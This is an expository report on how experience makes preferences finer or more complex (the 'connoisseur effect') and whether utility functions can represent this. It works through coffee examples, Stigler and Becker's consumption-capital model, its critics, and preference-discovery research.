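# Connoisseur effects: how experience makes preferences more complex, and whether utility functions can represent this

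## What changes when someone becomes a connoisseur, and what a utility function is

The connoisseur effect occurs when more experience with a kind of thing makes a person's preferences about it finer or more complex. People who taste many coffees, drink many beers or hear a lot of music often begin to notice differences they used to miss, and to choose based on them. Decision theory, the formal study of choice, usually starts with a fixed ranking of options and uses a utility function to describe it with numbers. Economists and philosophers dispute whether and how this approach can describe a ranking that keeps changing with experience.

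With coffee, the change can be sudden enough for people to date it. Quintão, Brito and Belk (2017), in *The Taste Transformation Ritual in the Specialty Coffee Market*, studied specialty coffee drinkers in Toronto, Montreal, Seattle and New York from August 2013 to July 2014. Quintão, who did the fieldwork, started as an ordinary Starbucks customer, moved on to single-origin coffees in independent shops and ended with espresso. Alan, an engineer he interviewed, placed the turning point in 2009, in a shop where he could finally perceive the differences between coffees, though he admitted that he only pretends to taste the tangerine or sugar cane that others report. Suzy, a biochemist, placed hers in the same year in San Francisco, when her fourth espresso of the day tasted sweet instead of having the bitterness she was used to. The sample is not representative of coffee drinkers, because Quintão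 looked for customers who took their coffee without milk or sugar and questioned the barista. It therefore leaves out anyone who tried for a year and tasted nothing new.

Beer drinkers' tastes seem to drift in a similar way. In *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs*, McAuley and Leskovec (2013) found that beginners on a rating site score almost all lagers higher than experts do, while experts score almost all strong ales higher than beginners do. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) quote Alfred Marshall's classic remark that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Marshall was discussing diminishing marginal utility, the principle that each additional unit of a thing adds less satisfaction than the one before. He did not count music as an exception, because the principle applies to a person whose tastes have had no time to change.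 His listener wants more music, but this is a connoisseur effect only if the listener also ranks performances more finely.

The phrase "connoisseur effect" has no settled technical use, so the definition above is a working one. Several related terms overlap with it. "Perceptual learning" means a lasting change in what a person can perceive, caused by experience or practice, and it may leave their preferences unchanged. "Acquired taste" usually means liking what one used to dislike, which need not involve any finer ranking. The closest term is the "Willat effect", the psychologist Seth Roberts's name for the change in liking that follows when people compare similar things side by side. In the account reprinted in Boing Boing's *The Willat Effect* (2011), Roberts's friend Carl Willat served him five limoncellos at once. Roberts had drunk plenty of limoncello before, but always one version at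 a time. Within seconds he came to like two of the five, which had more complex flavours. If he was right about the cause, the chance to compare matters more than years of experience.

In this report, a "connoisseur" is someone with long experience of one kind of thing, and a "novice" is either the same person before that experience or a comparable person without it. Neither word implies praise or blame. Whether the connoisseur also judges better is a separate question. David Hume thought this was true of the two kinsmen in his story who tasted leather and iron in a cask of wine.

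### Preference and utility

A preference relation is a person's ranking of options in pairs. Given x and y, the person may prefer x, prefer y, or be indifferent, in which case x and y tie. The relation's domain is the set of options it covers, such as four coffees or every beer on a website. A preference relation is complete if, for every pair of options in the domain, the person prefers one or is indifferent. It is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is also at least as good as z.

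A utility function assigns a real number to each option in such a way that a higher number always goes with the preferred option and tied options get the same number. Any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options has a utility function, and to build one it is enough to count. Give each option the number of options that rank strictly below it. Suppose the person prefers x to y. By transitivity, everything strictly below y is also strictly below x, and so is y itself, which does not count towards its own total. So x gets the higher number. If x and y tie, exactly the same options lie below both, and their numbers are equal. Completeness guarantees that every pair falls under one of these two cases. (With infinitely many options the count can break down, and the ranking then has to meet a further condition.)

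In the modern sense, a utility function is a way of writing down a person's ranking of things. It doesn't record why the person ranks them that way or how much the person enjoys them. In older economics, "utility" often meant an amount of pleasure or benefit, as the word suggests.

### Four coffees

Suppose four coffees differ only in bitterness and aroma. A is mild and aromatic, B is mild and flat, C is bitter and aromatic, and D is bitter and flat. The novice notices only mildness and likes it, so A and B tie for first and C and D tie for last. The connoisseur also notices aroma and ranks the coffees A, C, B, D, from best to worst.

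| Coffee | Character | Novice's utility | Connoisseur's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | mild and aromatic | 1 | 3 |
| B | mild and flat | 1 | 1 |
| C | bitter and aromatic | 0 | 2 |
| D | bitter and flat | 0 | 0 |

Only the order of the numbers within a column matters. For the connoisseur, 300, 1, 2 and 0 would work as well as 3, 1, 2 and 0, because both lists put A first, C second, B third and D last. Numbers in different columns can't be compared, because they belong to different rankings and nothing so far connects their scales. The change from 1 to 3 in A's row therefore doesn't mean that A has become three times as good.

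That freedom shrinks if the person ranks gambles too. A connoisseur might have to choose between C for certain and a coin toss that yields A or D. With the numbers in the table, the toss has an average utility of 1.5, less than C's 2, so a connoisseur who maximises average utility takes C. With 300 in place of 3, the average is 150 and the connoisseur would take the toss, so the two lists no longer represent the same preferences. When a ranking of gambles meets the usual axioms of expected utility theory, the spacing of the numbers matters, and only the zero point and the unit are conventional, as in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

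The four coffees make six pairs. The novice had two ties, A with B and C with D, and the connoisseur now prefers the aromatic coffee in each. Three strict preferences are unchanged: A over C, A over D and B over D. The last preference is reversed, since the novice preferred B, the mild and flat coffee, to C, the bitter and aromatic one, and the connoisseur prefers C.

The last pair shows the difference between a refinement and a reversal. A refinement breaks old ties but keeps every old strict preference, while a reversal turns a strict preference for x over y into one for y over x. If the novice's ranking had only been refined, the connoisseur would rank the coffees A, B, C, D, with utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0. We could then recover the novice's ranking by treating 3 and 2 as equal, and 1 and 0 as equal. Merging neighboring ranks in this way can't recover the novice's ranking from A, C, B, D,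 because C is now between A and B, so any merger of A and B would have to include C, which the novice ranked below both.

Learning to notice aroma can lead to either of these two changes, depending on which quality matters more to the drinker. Suppose drinkers give points for mildness and aroma to four coffees, of which the first is mild and aromatic, the second only mild, the third only aromatic, and the fourth neither. A novice gives one point for mildness and none for aroma, so the totals are 1, 1, 0 and 0. A connoisseur who gives one point for mildness and two for aroma gets totals of 3, 1, 2 and 0, which reverses the novice's ranking of the second and third coffees. A connoisseur who gives two points for mildness and one for aroma gets 3, 2, 1 and 0, which is the pure refinement because it breaks the novice's ties without reversing any ranking.

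### Five ways a preference can become more complex

"More complex" covers at least five changes, which often arrive together and are easy to confuse: ties break, new attributes start to matter, preferences reverse, gaps open in the ranking, and feelings about the options grow stronger or weaker. (An attribute is a feature of an option that a preference may depend on, such as mildness or aroma.)

Food research gives an example of broken ties. *How we learn to like* (Hong, 2025) reviews an experiment in which Indonesian consumers ate versions of stir-fried spinach made with doenjang, a Korean soybean paste that was new to them. At first they showed no clear preference among the versions, but after four exposures they could pick out the doenjang they thought suited the dish best. Hong infers that the tasters had built up a frame of reference. The result fits that reading, but the lack of clear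 differences at the start is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks, because it could also arise if tasters answered more or less at random or if their likes and dislikes cancelled out across the group.

A tie between two options often breaks because the person has started to notice a new attribute. Philosophers Peter Smith and Douglas Burnham answered a reader of a question-and-answer site who asked whether wine drinkers' taste improves or merely changes. In Smith and Burnham (2011), Smith replies that connoisseurs have different tastes in two senses: they prefer different wines, and they have different and more complex experiences as they drink. Some studies in Hong's review are consistent with this. When researchers asked people to tick every word that applied to a drink, heavy users of coffee and of chrysanthemum tea ticked more words that distinguished the samples than light users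 did, especially words for complex qualities such as "full-bodied".

Experience can also remove attributes. Korean consumers who were new to Gorgonzola, Emmental and Parmigiano Reggiano ticked bitterness and off-flavours less often after repeated tastings. Hong suggests that as these strong sensations fade, people can attend to flavours they missed at first. So a connoisseur's list of relevant attributes may drop some of the novice's as well as add new ones. We can't infer this list from a ranking alone, because someone may learn to detect a note of cedar without caring about it, so their perception becomes richer while their preferences stay the same.

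Preferences can reverse with experience in either direction, towards stronger flavours or weaker ones. Americans with more experience of kimchi tend to prefer it spicier and more fermented, although this is a comparison between people, and those who liked strong kimchi from the start may simply have eaten more of it. In an iced-tea study that Hong also reports, tasters first preferred the stronger tea but came to prefer the weaker one after drinking both repeatedly. There is nothing connoisseur-like about this reversal, since people may just have tired of the strong tea, and their ranking of the two teas is as simple as it was before. Reversals therefore belong to the connoisseur effect only when they come with added complexity, as in the four-coffee example, where B and C change places because aroma has begun to matter.

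A gap is a pair of options that a person neither ranks nor regards as tied. For example, a drinker who used to lump all dark coffees together may now know a floral Ethiopian coffee and a heavy Sumatran one very well. Neither seems better, but calling them equally good seems wrong too. A small improvement helps to tell a gap from a tie. If the coffees were tied, the drinker would prefer a slightly fresher batch of the Ethiopian to the Sumatran, but if there is a gap, they may still not prefer it. A preference relation with a gap is incomplete, and no utility function can represent it, because a utility function gives each option a number and any two numbers are either equal or unequal. Star ratings can't show gaps for the same reason, so a reviewer who rates two beers records a ranking or a tie even if they believe neither.

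Finally, strength of feeling can change while the order of preferences stays the same. For example, McAuley and Leskovec's expert beer raters score the worst beers lower and the best beers higher than beginners do. An ordinary utility function over the beers can't capture this because it represents only their order. Capturing it requires gambles, prices or some other measure of how far apart the options lie. Stronger feeling may not count as "complexity", but people often mention it when they describe how they came to love fine wine or good coffee.

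Roberts did so in a story about sake that Eat This Podcast quotes. He went to a tasting of about 140 sakes in San Francisco, and a few hours later he despised the affordable one he used to buy regularly. The only sake he still liked cost $80 a bottle, and he never bought another. This is one man's recollection, and it doesn't include how he would have ranked those sakes before the tasting. If he always thought the expensive sake was better, then only the strength of his preference between the two changed. But if the options also include buying no sake and keeping the money, one of his preferences reversed, because he used to prefer buying the affordable bottle to going without and now he prefers going without. Which of the five changes a person has undergone can therefore depend on which options are included.

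Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, classifies changes differently, distinguishing between replacing an old value, adding a new one to those already held, and refining a value by making it more nuanced. Her example of refinement is Clara, who first takes honesty to mean not knowingly saying false things and later extends it to rule out deceptive behaviour that involves no false statement. Ammann's categories describe changes in the values behind a ranking, while the five changes above mostly concern the ranking itself, so "refinement" means something different in each. Clara's more nuanced honesty could easily reverse her preference between two ways of keeping a secret, whereas refinement in the sense used for the coffees never reverses a preference.

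### From one stage to the next

If a person's preferences have no gaps, a utility function can still describe them at any one time. The novice's and the connoisseur's rankings of the four coffees are both complete and transitive, so each has a utility function, as shown in the table. But no single utility function over the four coffees fits both stages, because it would have to give B a higher number than C and C a higher number than B.

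We can accurately record the change by keeping both functions and labelling them "before" and "after", but this leaves out a lot. We can't predict the second function from the first. A drinker who starts with 1, 1, 0 and 0 might end up ranking the coffees A, C, B, D, or A, B, C, D, or, if they turn out to dislike aroma, B, D, A, C. The two functions also don't show whether the drinker has gained anything by the change, or what a novice who expects it should do about it.

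Ammann holds that a change of values is genuine only if it could have taken a different path. If the outcome was inevitable, she thinks it is better to speak of a fixed, latent value unfolding. For the four coffees, the question is then whether something stayed constant while B and C changed places, and if so, what. There are five main answers.

- Skill grows and tastes stay the same: for Stigler and Becker, practice makes the drinker better at producing enjoyment out of coffee, and the desire for that enjoyment never alters.
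- Experience reveals tastes that were already there: in *Preference Discovery*, an economics paper that builds on work by Charles Plott, people have stable preferences from the start and must learn them by trying things, so the drinker may have preferred C to B all along without knowing it.
- New attributes start to count: aroma enters the ranking for the first time, while the way the drinker would weigh aroma against mildness was fixed beforehand.
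- Tastes really change: the drinker preferred B then and prefers C now, and no constant preference lies underneath.
- Some preferences escape every utility function: experience can leave a person with a ranking, such as one with gaps, that no assignment of numbers to the options reproduces.

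## The view that skill grows while tastes stay the same

Stigler and Becker agree with Marshall that hearing good music often leads people to want more of it, but they think this happens because listeners get better at listening, and that no one's taste has to change. On their account, an hour with a string quartet gives a practised listener more enjoyment than it gives a beginner, so the practised listener has more reason to spend the hour that way, even if the two value enjoyment equally.

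Stigler and Becker's Latin title means "there is no disputing about tastes". People usually take the saying as advice to stop arguing once they find that they like different things. Stigler and Becker take it to mean that nobody argues about tastes for the same reason that nobody argues about the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. So they hold that tastes are stable over time and much alike from person to person. The connoisseur effect mainly tests the claim about stability, because the novice and the connoisseur can be the same person at different times.

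### Music appreciation and its price

In traditional consumer theory, people get utility directly from the things they buy. Stigler and Becker used what was then a new theory, in which people combine purchases with their own time and skill to produce what they want. They call these products "commodities", a term that here includes things like an evening's enjoyment. A listener's utility is given by an unchanging function U(M, Z), where M is the amount of music appreciation the listener produces and Z stands for all other commodities.

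People produce music appreciation (M) from listening time and music capital, which is the training and skill that help them appreciate music. More of either yields more appreciation, and more capital also increases the appreciation gained from each extra hour of listening. Capital grows with past appreciation, much as workers learn on the job. Education probably adds to it too, which would explain why educated people listen to more "good" music (defined as music that educated people like). Such a stock of skill is called "consumption capital".

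Nobody sells appreciation by the unit, but it still has a cost, because the listener could have spent the time earning money. Economists call a cost of this kind a shadow price. Here it has two parts:

shadow price of appreciation = w/MP − A

The first part is the hourly wage, w, divided by the marginal product of listening time, MP, which is the extra appreciation from one more hour. A is the value of the future listening time that today's appreciation will save by adding to the listener's skill.

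Suppose that appreciation equals skill multiplied by hours, and that the listener could earn $20 an hour. A beginner with a skill of 1 takes an hour to produce a unit of appreciation, so w/MP is $20. If skill doubles to 2, a unit takes half an hour and w/MP is $10. The shadow price is w/MP minus A. If an extra unit today saves the beginner a quarter of an hour later, A is $5 and the shadow price is $15. A listener with a skill of 2 at the very end of life has no future listening time to save, so A is zero and the shadow price is $10. The listener does best when the ratio of the marginal utilities of M and Z equals the ratio of their shadow prices, so a person with unchanged tastes consumes more appreciation relative to other things as its shadow price falls.

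The price can also rise as skill grows. If the beginner's extra unit saved three quarters of an hour later on, A would be $15 and the beginner would pay only $5, less than the skilled listener pays at the end. Stigler and Becker argue that A changes little while people are young, because losing one year matters little when many remain. The growth of skill should then outweigh the change in A, so the price should fall. In old age the price may rise again, since there is less time left to benefit from practice and a large stock of skill takes more effort to maintain. They conclude that addiction to music may be stronger in younger people than in older ones.

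### Good and bad addictions

A listener who gets more out of music may not spend more time on it. Suppose our listener, with a skill of 1, listens for four hours a week and gets four units of appreciation. If skill doubles, the same four hours would give eight units. Listening time would then rise to six hours if the listener now wants twelve units, or fall to three if six units are enough.

Whether listening time grows with experience depends on the elasticity of demand for appreciation, which measures how strongly the quantity people want responds to the price. In this example, demand is elastic if halving the price more than doubles the quantity, and inelastic if it less than doubles it. Listening time is more likely to grow when demand is elastic. Stigler and Becker expected this to surprise many readers, because people tend to associate addiction with demand that hardly responds to price.

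They call the music habit a "beneficial" addiction because past consumption adds to capital, and they call an addiction "harmful" if past consumption reduces it. The term "harmful" doesn't imply that the user is unwise or hurts anyone else. A heroin user produces euphoria, and each high increases the amount of heroin needed to produce the next one. A person who foresees this loss of capital may never start. Suppose someone who used to get four units of euphoria from four doses now needs two doses for each unit. If demand is inelastic, the user might cut back only to three units, which take six doses, so heroin use goes up while euphoria goes down.

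If this account is right, a tax on an addictive good should reduce consumption a lot when the addiction is beneficial and only a little when it is harmful, which economists could check.

Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette, in *Demand*, a chapter in a handbook of cultural economics, support the claim about elasticity with a simpler version of the model, in which appreciation is skill times the quantity of art consumed, and skill grows each period in proportion to the previous period's consumption. Demand for appreciation is certain to rise as its shadow price falls only if people discount the future at no more than the rate of interest, so an impatient listener's demand may decline. Stigler and Becker avoid this problem because they think that stable preferences, applied consistently, imply no discounting at all, though this makes their model somewhat less realistic.

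On the skill view, theatregoing grows with exposure because demand is elastic, but ticket sales don't provide a clean test of this. Most of the estimates that Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette review suggest that demand for live performances responds only weakly to price. However, a ticket is only one of the things a person needs to produce appreciation, so demand can be elastic in the shadow price of appreciation and inelastic in the price of tickets. Many studies also measure prices badly, by dividing total revenue by the number of seats. In their own earlier survey work on theatre, the two economists estimated an elasticity of about 1, with a peak of 1.47 among the most experienced theatregoers, for whom a 1% price rise would cut demand by about 1.5%. Those figures would fit the skill view, but they were inferred with a rival model, in which people discover a fixed taste by going to plays,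 so they aren't independent evidence that skill grows.

### Adding skill to the four coffees

The music model explains why someone might want more music, but not why they might come to prefer one performance to another. To explain a finer ranking, the theory needs more than one kind of enjoyment and a separate skill for at least one of them. For the four coffees, we can score mildness and aroma as 0 or 1 and write:

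u = mildness + S × aroma

Here S is the drinker's skill at enjoying aroma.

| Coffee | Mildness | Aroma | u when S = 0 | u when S = 0.5 | u when S = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With S = 0 the formula gives the novice's ranking, and with S = 2 it gives the connoisseur's. No utility function over the four coffees alone could give both rankings. The formula can because its options are combinations of a coffee and a level of skill, so C drunk by a novice and C drunk by a connoisseur are different options, with utilities of 0 and 2. The taste that stays fixed is a taste for enjoyment, in which a unit of enjoyment from aroma always counts as much as a unit from mildness.

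A single general skill would not work, because multiplying the enjoyment of every coffee by the same positive number leaves their ranking unchanged, including any ties. Tripling the novice's 1, 1, 0 and 0, for example, gives 3, 3, 0 and 0. The music capital in Stigler and Becker's example is general in this way, since they don't distinguish one piece of music from another. Their wider framework allows any number of commodities, each with its own skills, so they could accept the coffee formula. But they would then have to explain why practice improves the enjoyment of aroma and not of mildness.

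If S grows gradually from 0, the novice's ties break at once, but B and C change places only after S passes 1. Under the formula, every drinker should therefore go through the pure refinement A, B, C, D before reaching A, C, B, D. The formula gives B, D, A, C, the ranking of a drinker who turns out to dislike aroma, only if S is below −1, and it is hard to see what a negative skill at enjoying something would be. We could keep the claim that tastes are stable by saying that this drinker always had a latent dislike of aroma, but we would then have to give up the claim that tastes are alike from person to person.

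If skill grows only out of past enjoyment, a drinker with S = 0 will never develop any, because she gets no enjoyment from aroma. Stigler and Becker can appeal to education, such as a barista explaining what to look for. In Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette's version, skill depends on the quantity consumed, so drinking enough aromatic coffee would start it. The specialty coffee drinkers Quintão studied both drank the coffee and questioned their baristas, so their stories fit both versions.

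### Fans and non-fans

Two people with the same tastes and facing the same prices may still settle into different habits. McCain (1979) explores this in *Reflections on the Cultivation of Taste*, using Kelvin Lancaster's idea that people want the characteristics they perceive in goods rather than the goods themselves. If the underlying demand for a characteristic is elastic, cultivating a taste for it leads to more consumption, and there may be more than one equilibrium, or level of consumption at which a person's habits stop changing.

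The listener from the earlier example shows how this can happen. Suppose that five hours of music a week are enough to raise skill from 1 to 2 and keep it there, and that with less practice it stays at or returns to 1. With elastic demand, the listener chooses four hours when unskilled and six when skilled. Either habit can then last, because four hours are too few to build the skill and six are enough to keep it. A month of free concerts could turn a non-fan into a permanent fan. With inelastic demand, the skilled listener would choose only three hours, lose the skill and go back to four, so only the non-fan's habit would last.

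*Reflections on the Cultivation of Taste* offers multiple equilibria as a possible explanation for why a taste can develop suddenly, why people divide into fans and outsiders, and why some countries drink coffee and others tea, seemingly arbitrarily. This helps Stigler and Becker's case, because people with identical tastes could end up with very different consumption habits through small accidents of exposure. But it also means that we can't predict who will be a fan from current wages and market prices without knowing the person's history.

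How far ahead people look also matters. McCain (1981), in *Cultivation of Taste, Catastrophe Theory, and the Demand for Works of Art*, considers both shortsighted and farsighted consumers, who may calculate their choices or proceed by trial and error. In the example, a shortsighted listener stops at four hours because the fifth isn't worth it today. A farsighted listener counts the future benefit, A, and may put in the fifth hour as an investment. Stigler and Becker's listener always looks ahead in this way, so they have more trouble explaining why someone with the same taste for music as everyone else never becomes a fan.

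### Is constant taste a discovery?

McCain describes his subject as a change of taste, in which consumption alters one parameter of the utility function. The coffee formula also has one changing parameter, S. We can read S as a skill, or as the weight the drinker gives to aroma, in which case the drinker's taste has changed. Both readings are equally simple and give the same ranking at every stage. We can always write a person's history into a utility function somehow, so finding a formula with constant tastes does little to show that tastes are constant.

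Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, make this point against Stigler and Becker. They distinguish derived preferences, which rest on other preferences and beliefs, from fundamental ones, which don't rest on any other preference. Someone who wants the lottery ticket in your left hand because they believe it is the winning one has a derived preference. On the skill view, the preference for C over B is also derived, and the fundamental preference is for enjoyment. Strohmaier and Messerli accept that one can build such a model for many apparent changes of taste, but that doesn't show the model is right. They think it is probably wrong for heroin, which interferes with the nervous system. If preferences are states of that system, it would be surprising if none of the fundamental ones changed. This argument is less persuasive for coffee tasting, because practice would presumably change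 the brain whether the drinker was acquiring a skill or a new taste.

They also reject the claim that no other approach is as general and powerful as assuming stable tastes. A model in which tastes can change includes stable tastes as a special case, so it can't be less general. The case for stable tastes must then be that they make explanations simpler and less ad hoc. Bradley (2009) doubts even this in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, because the changes in belief we would have to assume to keep tastes constant "may well be as ad hoc as the assumptions about taste changes" they replace.

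*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* compares three ways preferences might change. In the first, people only gain information. In the second, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, their prior beliefs can change as well. Their fundamental desires can change only in the third, "generalized conditioning". The growth of a skill can fit the first model if we treat it as information about oneself. The drinker learns that a cup of C now gives two units of enjoyment instead of none, and chooses it for the enjoyment they wanted all along. But we need the third model to describe a drinker who learns nothing new about coffee or their own enjoyment and simply comes to care more about aroma.

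Some economists of the Austrian school, who study markets through the meaning people attach to their choices, think the approach is a verbal trick. Gene Callahan, in a Mises Daily article that borrows the title *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, accuses Stigler and Becker of defining changes in taste out of existence. Defenders of constant tastes sometimes say economists shouldn't appeal to changes in taste because nobody can observe them. Callahan replies that nobody can observe consumption capital either. He also asks why heroin users keep pursuing a shrinking euphoria if they have the same tastes as music lovers, who get more from every hour, and why music lovers don't take heroin if it is still the better choice.

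Part of the answer could be that people start with different skills and then, as in the example of fans and non-fans, settle into different habits. But this doesn't explain why people's first steps differ, and Stigler and Becker admit they don't know. They say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

Their main defence is that the assumption of stable tastes is useful. They call it "an assertion about the world", but they also say that nobody can prove it directly and that economists should judge it by its results. A change in taste is compatible with any behaviour, so an economist who explains a puzzle that way can stop there. An economist who assumes stable tastes has to find a change in prices or incomes, and economic theory limits what those can do. For example, a 70-year-old has less reason to train their palate than a 25-year-old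 with the same tastes and wage, because the 70-year-old has fewer years in which to benefit. This defence has been fairly successful within economics. Hargreaves Heap, in *What to Do about Preference Change?* (2024), still described changing preferences as a "blind spot" for the discipline.

Stigler and Becker's approach constrains explanations less than it appears to, because the economist chooses the commodities. They quote the sociologist Herbert Blumer, who thought that tastes usually start out vague and become refined and stable through experience, which is close to the connoisseur effect. Blumer was writing about fashion, and they answer that fashionable people produce "social distinction", a commodity that takes a trained eye for the novelties others will approve. A coffee drinker who switches from B to C could be getting better at enjoying aroma or better at impressing the other customers.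 Alan, the engineer who pretends to taste tangerine, may be doing both. We can sometimes tell these apart, since distinction needs an audience and aroma doesn't, so it would help to know what the drinker makes at home.

Distinguishing a skill from a change of taste is harder. Wages and remaining years may predict how much time someone will spend on coffee, but we can't infer from them whether that time improves the drinker's abilities or changes what the drinker cares about. Blind tastings would help. If the drinker couldn't tell A from B at first but now can, a skill has grown, and it may explain why the drinker is no longer indifferent between them. But if the drinker could always tell them apart and used not to care, then S has to be a skill at enjoying aroma rather than detecting it, and our only evidence for that skill is the change in preference it is supposed to explain.

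## The view that experience reveals tastes already there

The skill view does not easily explain a coffee drinker who could always tell A from B but once didn't care which she got. Another explanation is that her taste was there before her first cup, but she had to drink coffee for a while to find out whether she liked aroma.

Charles Plott set out the general idea, which he called the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He was writing about markets and committees, not connoisseurs in particular. According to *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024), Plott thought that everyone has coherent preferences but that people's choices don't always show them. In his view, biases can sway people who are new to a task, but with enough practice and enough at stake, they arrive at "considered choices"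 that reflect stable underlying preferences.

Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, distinguish "institutional" learning, which is about the rules, from "value learning", which is about one's own tastes. Someone who bids badly in an auction may not have understood the rules, while someone who orders the wrong coffee may not know what she likes. Only value learning could explain the connoisseur effect.

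Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette apply the idea to the arts under the name "learning by consuming". Their theatregoer has a given taste for theatre but doesn't know how strong it is. Each play surprises her a little, pleasantly or unpleasantly, and she revises her estimate:

experienced taste = expected taste + surprise

Beforehand, she expects the surprise to be zero on average, because if she expected a pleasant surprise, she would already have raised her estimate.

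Consumption capital always grows as people listen to more music, but learning by consuming can lead people in different directions. After seeing the same 20 plays, one person may buy a season ticket while another never goes again. The theory can therefore explain why some people never become fans, which Stigler and Becker had trouble doing. Tastes are still stable in this theory, as they claimed, but differ from person to person.

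The shadow price of appreciation is also simpler, because it is the ticket price divided by the person's taste. If a ticket costs $20 and she estimates her taste at 1, a unit of appreciation costs her $20. If a run of good plays raises her estimate to 1.25, the cost falls to $16, and if a run of bad ones lowers it to 0.8, the cost rises to $25. As with a growing skill, a lower cost means more evenings at the theatre only if her demand for appreciation is elastic. Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette think skill may also grow, and that the two processes may matter at different stages of a theatregoer's life.

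### A drinker who doesn't know whether she likes aroma

The four coffees show how a discovery can look like a change of taste. Suppose a drinker knows that mildness adds 1 to her utility. Aroma either adds 2 or subtracts 2, depending on her taste, but she has no idea which, so she gives each a probability of one half. Her expected utility from a coffee is the average over the two cases, which for A, the mild and aromatic coffee, is ½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) = 1.

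| Coffee | Expected utility before tasting | Utility if she likes aroma | Utility if she dislikes aroma |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (mild, aromatic) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| B (mild, flat) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C (bitter, aromatic) | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| D (bitter, flat) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before tasting, she ranks the coffees as the novice did. If she tastes an aromatic coffee and finds that she likes it, she ranks the coffees as the connoisseur did. If she dislikes it, her ranking is B, D, A, C, which the skill view could produce only with a negative skill.

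At the start A and B are tied because she thinks aroma matters a lot but doesn't know whether she likes or dislikes it. Any news about this will break the tie without changing her underlying taste. If she likes aroma, her utilities were 3, 1, 2 and 0 all along, and her old preference for B over C was a mistake, though a reasonable one given what she knew.

The example depends on distinguishing the ranking she acts on from the ranking she would act on if she knew her own tastes. The first reflects her beliefs as well as her tastes, so it can change with every cup. The fixed utility function represents the second. The sizes of the differences in utility matter because she is choosing between gambles. If disliking aroma lowered her utility by 3 instead of 2, she would start out preferring B to A rather than being indifferent between them.

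One cup rarely settles the matter, because beans and baristas vary. Suppose a person who likes aroma enjoys an aromatic cup 60% of the time, and a person who dislikes it enjoys one 40% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability that she likes aroma after one enjoyable cup:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

Aroma's expected contribution is now 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. Coffees A, B, C and D score 1.4, 1, 0.4 and 0, so ranking them in that order is a pure refinement. After three enjoyable cups in a row, the probability is about 0.77 and aroma's expected contribution is about 1.09, so C overtakes B.

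A drinker whose skill at enjoying aroma grows steadily also passes through the ranking A, B, C, D before reaching A, C, B, D. So we can't tell from this sequence whether someone is gaining a skill or learning what her tastes already are. Bad cups are more informative, because if the learner's first aromatic cup disappoints her, her ranking becomes B, A, D, C, which no positive level of skill would produce.

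Tasting also has a price. Suppose the shop sells only B and C, and that one cup of C would tell her for certain whether she likes aroma. Today B would give her 1 and C an expected 0, so trying C costs her 1. If she turns out to like it, she gains 1 on every later cup by drinking C instead of B. If she doesn't, she goes back to B and loses nothing more. The chance of liking it is one half, so each later cup adds 0.5 to the value of the experiment:

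value of trying C once = 0.5 × (number of later cups) − 1

With two later cups she expects to break even, and with ten she expects to gain 4. If this is the last coffee of her life, she should have B. So the discovery view, like the skill view, implies that old people have less reason to experiment than young ones.

The two views have different implications when the shop will sell only C tomorrow. Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, gives axioms for a person who learns what a thing is worth to her by consuming it. Cooke proves that we could infer what she is unsure of, and how she learns, from her preferences over pairs of something to consume now and a menu to choose from later. In the coffee shop, the learner has a reason to try C today only if she will have a choice tomorrow. If the shop will serve only C, the information is useless to her and she may as well enjoy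 B today. A drinker who is building up a skill still has a reason to practise on C, because practice will make tomorrow's C taste better.

### What people never get round to trying

In *Preference Discovery*, Jason Delaney, Sarah Jacobson and Thorsten Moenig ask whether people would find their tastes if those tastes were fixed and hidden. One of the three, for example, had assumed for most of her life that she wouldn't like celeriac, but she liked it when she finally tried it. She suspects that she is still missing out on other vegetables.

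To study this, they built an online shopping game, which 646 people in the United States completed in February 2018. The shop sold ten made-up fruits and bread, which was always available and gave 65 points a unit. The computer gave each player a fixed, secret value for each fruit, between 50 and 80 points. The player saw only a starting guess, which could be wrong by up to 25 points in some games and 49 in others. Buying one unit of a fruit revealed its true value. Players had 10 or 20 rounds, with three or six units to spend in each, and each fruit was available in about a quarter or a half of the rounds. At the end, the points were converted into cash, $4.80 on average.

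By the end of the 20-round games, players had tried about 87% of the goods and had almost stopped trying new ones. Half of them had tried every good, compared with 16% in the 10-round games. Missing a good costs a player money only if it is a fruit that is better than bread, and 58% of players in the 20-round games had found all of those fruits, compared with 26% in the 10-round games.

The fruits that players left untried tended to be rare, to have a low starting guess, or to appear alongside others that looked better. A fruit on sale half the time was about 11 percentage points more likely to have been tried than one on sale a quarter of the time. Players with less to spend also tried fewer fruits.

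The economists counted a reversal whenever a player bought more of one fruit than another after doing the opposite in an earlier round. Excluding the first five rounds, when players had made few choices to contradict, reversals became rarer as the game went on. But not all of them came from learning. In 21% of choices, players bought a good they had already tried when they knew that another good on sale was worth more, which looks like plain error.

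The game also made players pessimistic about fruits they hadn't tried. Their starting guesses were right on average, but they usually bought the fruits they overrated and discovered the mistake, while they didn't buy the ones they underrated. By the last round of the long games, players were underrating the fruits they had never tried by about 15 points. If coffee drinkers learn in the same way, most of their remaining mistakes will be about coffees they expect to dislike.

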